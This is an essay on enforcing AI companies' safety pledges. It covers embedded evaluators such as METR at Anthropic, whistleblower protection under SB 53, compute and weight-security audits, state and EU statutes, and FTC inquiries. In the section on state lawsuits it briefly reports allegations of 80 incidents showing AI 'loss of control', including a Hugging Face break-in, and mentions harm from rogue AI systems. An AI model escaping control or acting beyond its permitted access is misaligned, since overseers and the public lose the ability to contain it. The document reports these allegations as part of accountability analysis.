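On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. METR is in the highest tier and can publish without approval, while SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs approval to publish.

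OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories |
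| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI must approve staff for conversations or join in arranging them; it can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations, for six weeks | No published results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

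Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR has more freedom at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, except on the excluded subjects, Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's team much as they would to a colleague.

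Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

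Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, though it plausibly satisfies the Joint Commitment. This seems right on the published terms. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI may still do what Altman said. Outsiders can judge this only because the evaluators insisted on being free to describe their conditions.

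METR has already shown what an outsider can find with good access. In a separate project that began before the embedding programme, it reviewed internal data and interviewed researchers at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

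*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it gave readers less reason to doubt it than Anthropic had.

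The public still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

### Employees who report breaches

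Evaluators may not know where to look unless an employee tells them. Employees who report a broken voluntary pledge have had little legal protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changes this for large developers by requiring them to follow their published safety frameworks. An employee who reports that her company ignored its framework is now reporting a violation of the law.

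SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not to a journalist or an outside evaluator. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

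This gap may matter at OpenAI. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, think they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

Protection could greatly affect q. If five people know about a breach, raising each one's chance of reporting it from 1 to 5 per cent raises the chance that at least one of them does from about 5 to 23 per cent. A report to the attorney general also reaches someone who can impose a penalty, although the public may not hear about it until there is a lawsuit.

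### Checking how computing power is used

A pledge to stop training a large model can be partly checked by monitoring the computers that training requires. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the training threshold above which SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the site's electricity use could tell roughly how busy the chips were, but not whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

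To let an inspector check whether it trained a model as it declared, a developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. The inspector could then repeat some of the segments between copies. If the developer has falsified 20 of a run's 1,000 segments, an inspector who repeats 50 at random has about a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one falsified segment. The check uses about 5 per cent as much computing power as the run.

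Such checks are still mostly a research proposal. They would raise q but add no penalty of their own. They could not reveal a training run on chips the inspector does not know about, or whether the developer interpreted its safety tests honestly. They might be most useful between rivals that have each promised to pause only while the other does, since an inspector could visit both.

### What the statutes require

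SB 53's main duties apply to frontier model developers whose annual revenue is above $500 million. They must publish a framework covering, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and secure unreleased model weights. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

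SB 53 therefore makes a developer more likely to be caught breaking its safety framework and raises the penalty for doing so. It gives the developer something like what Schelling called the right to be sued, because others have more reason to believe a framework that a court can enforce. But a developer can still weaken its framework if it does so openly, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

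New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models adequately against cyberattack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. Unlike under the voluntary schemes, the developer does not choose who inspects its models and documents.

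| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Most of what developers send to the Commission stays confidential, so the EU's powers may raise the chance that a regulator discovers a breach much more than the chance that the public does.

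Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028, so a developer could not stop them after an unwelcome result. Congress could override some or all of the state laws, however. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced much state law with federal rules.

### Promises as statements to consumers

A pledge may be enforceable even if no statute mentions AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. If a developer falsely tells customers that it tests every model before release, the Commission can act on that statement without showing that the law required the tests.

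The agency has done this with security promises. Twitter had told users that it protected their private information, but intruders gained administrative control of the service in 2009. Twitter settled the agency's case by accepting an order about its future conduct. In 2022 it paid $150 million for breaking that order by targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for security. The case suggests that a company often faces a large penalty only if it breaks the order that followed its first broken promise.

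This law is harder to apply to safety pledges. A company that says it "will aim" to do something has promised little, and a promise it meant to keep may not have been deceptive when made. The agency would also have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers, which is easier for a claim about a chatbot's safety than for one about the company's internal research.

The FTC's inquiry into AI developers may test these limits. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said it would examine unfair and deceptive practices and would probably also cover harm from rogue AI systems. Keith (2026) noted on 1 October, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations or what action might follow.

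In the latest known step, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information on 14 October, which it confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents on incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials. It would need both to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The demands are not accusations, but the companies have to answer them, so the demands could raise q even if the agency never brings a case.

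States can sue under their own consumer laws. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws in the same week. California brought a separate suit in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, but a court case could force OpenAI to produce records that would confirm or refute it.

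### Checking a pledge to secure model weights

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that copies of its model weights exist only on listed machines, and that nobody can move a copy without two people's approval. An auditor with good access could compare the list with the developer's systems, read the access logs, interview the engineers and try to take a copy out. If 4 of 40 listed machines are badly protected and the auditor tests 10 at random, it has a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one badly protected machine.

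The auditor could not be sure the list was complete, because an engineer might have made a forty-first copy for an experiment and forgotten about it. A thief who knows how to avoid the logs will not appear in them, and tests run in March do not establish what the company does in April.

The public would learn less than the auditor. Under terms like METR's, the auditor could publish its view of whether the company had kept to its framework and whether redactions had affected its account, but probably not which machines were vulnerable. This would still improve on Wang and colleagues' scores for the security of model weights, because an auditor could tell whether a company had neglected security or had just not disclosed its measures.

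If outsiders can recognize the weakness from a published report half the time, the chance that they learn about it is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would then cost the developer $350,000 on average, which may be less than it saves by neglecting security. In the EU, the maximum fine for a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, so the expected cost at the same probability is $210 million. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but the same audit could have a very different effect in California and the EU.

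A theft of model weights might also remain secret. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a theft that had caused neither might therefore have no duty under that provision to tell California. The public would have to trust the company to notice and disclose the theft, and the auditor to have known where to look.

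### Objections to outside checks

Developers object that evidence about safety can also help their competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

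This is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but not from everyone. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report and judged the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator would be a more independent reader. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish but requires them to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

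Access also creates a security risk, since anyone who can inspect a company's systems might steal from them or have their own account hacked. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer could discourage staff from speaking freely, and a ban on working at two companies at once would make it harder to compare them. Company devices and a secure office reduce the risk with fewer drawbacks.

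Auditors may also be lenient with the companies they depend on. Suppose an auditor's clients all pay the same fee. If it reports a breach, it loses that client. If it conceals one, it has a 20 per cent chance of being found out and losing them all. An auditor with n clients keeps n − 1 fees if it reports the breach and an average of 0.8n if it conceals it, so reporting is more profitable only if it has more than five clients. There are few leading AI developers, so a specialist auditor may not have that many.

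METR's record is some evidence against this worry. In May 2026, METR publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded survey of staff (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR wider access five months later. But METR takes no fees, and its reputation makes it risky to dismiss. A paid consultancy might behave differently. Letting a regulator choose the auditor would remove much of the problem, provided the regulator had the expertise to choose well.

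The hardest objection to liability to answer is that it may make pledges vaguer. If a company can be fined for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, its lawyers will prefer the vague one. Mowshowitz quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who accuses Anthropic of creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. One would expect this from a company that wanted to limit what a court could enforce, though there could be other reasons for keeping two documents.

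Legislators can specify what a safety framework must contain. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but largely leaves developers to decide how strict their promises are. It also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which reduces the legal risk to an honest company that makes a mistake.

Customers and governments could also treat a vague pledge as evidence that the developer may not keep it. A reliable developer risks less than an unreliable one by making a precise, enforceable promise, just as the maker of a good car spends less on warranty repairs. If buyers rewarded precision, reliable developers would have a reason to offer it, and unreliable ones would find it risky to do the same. This would work only if at least one developer were willing to go first and buyers read the pledges closely enough to notice the difference.
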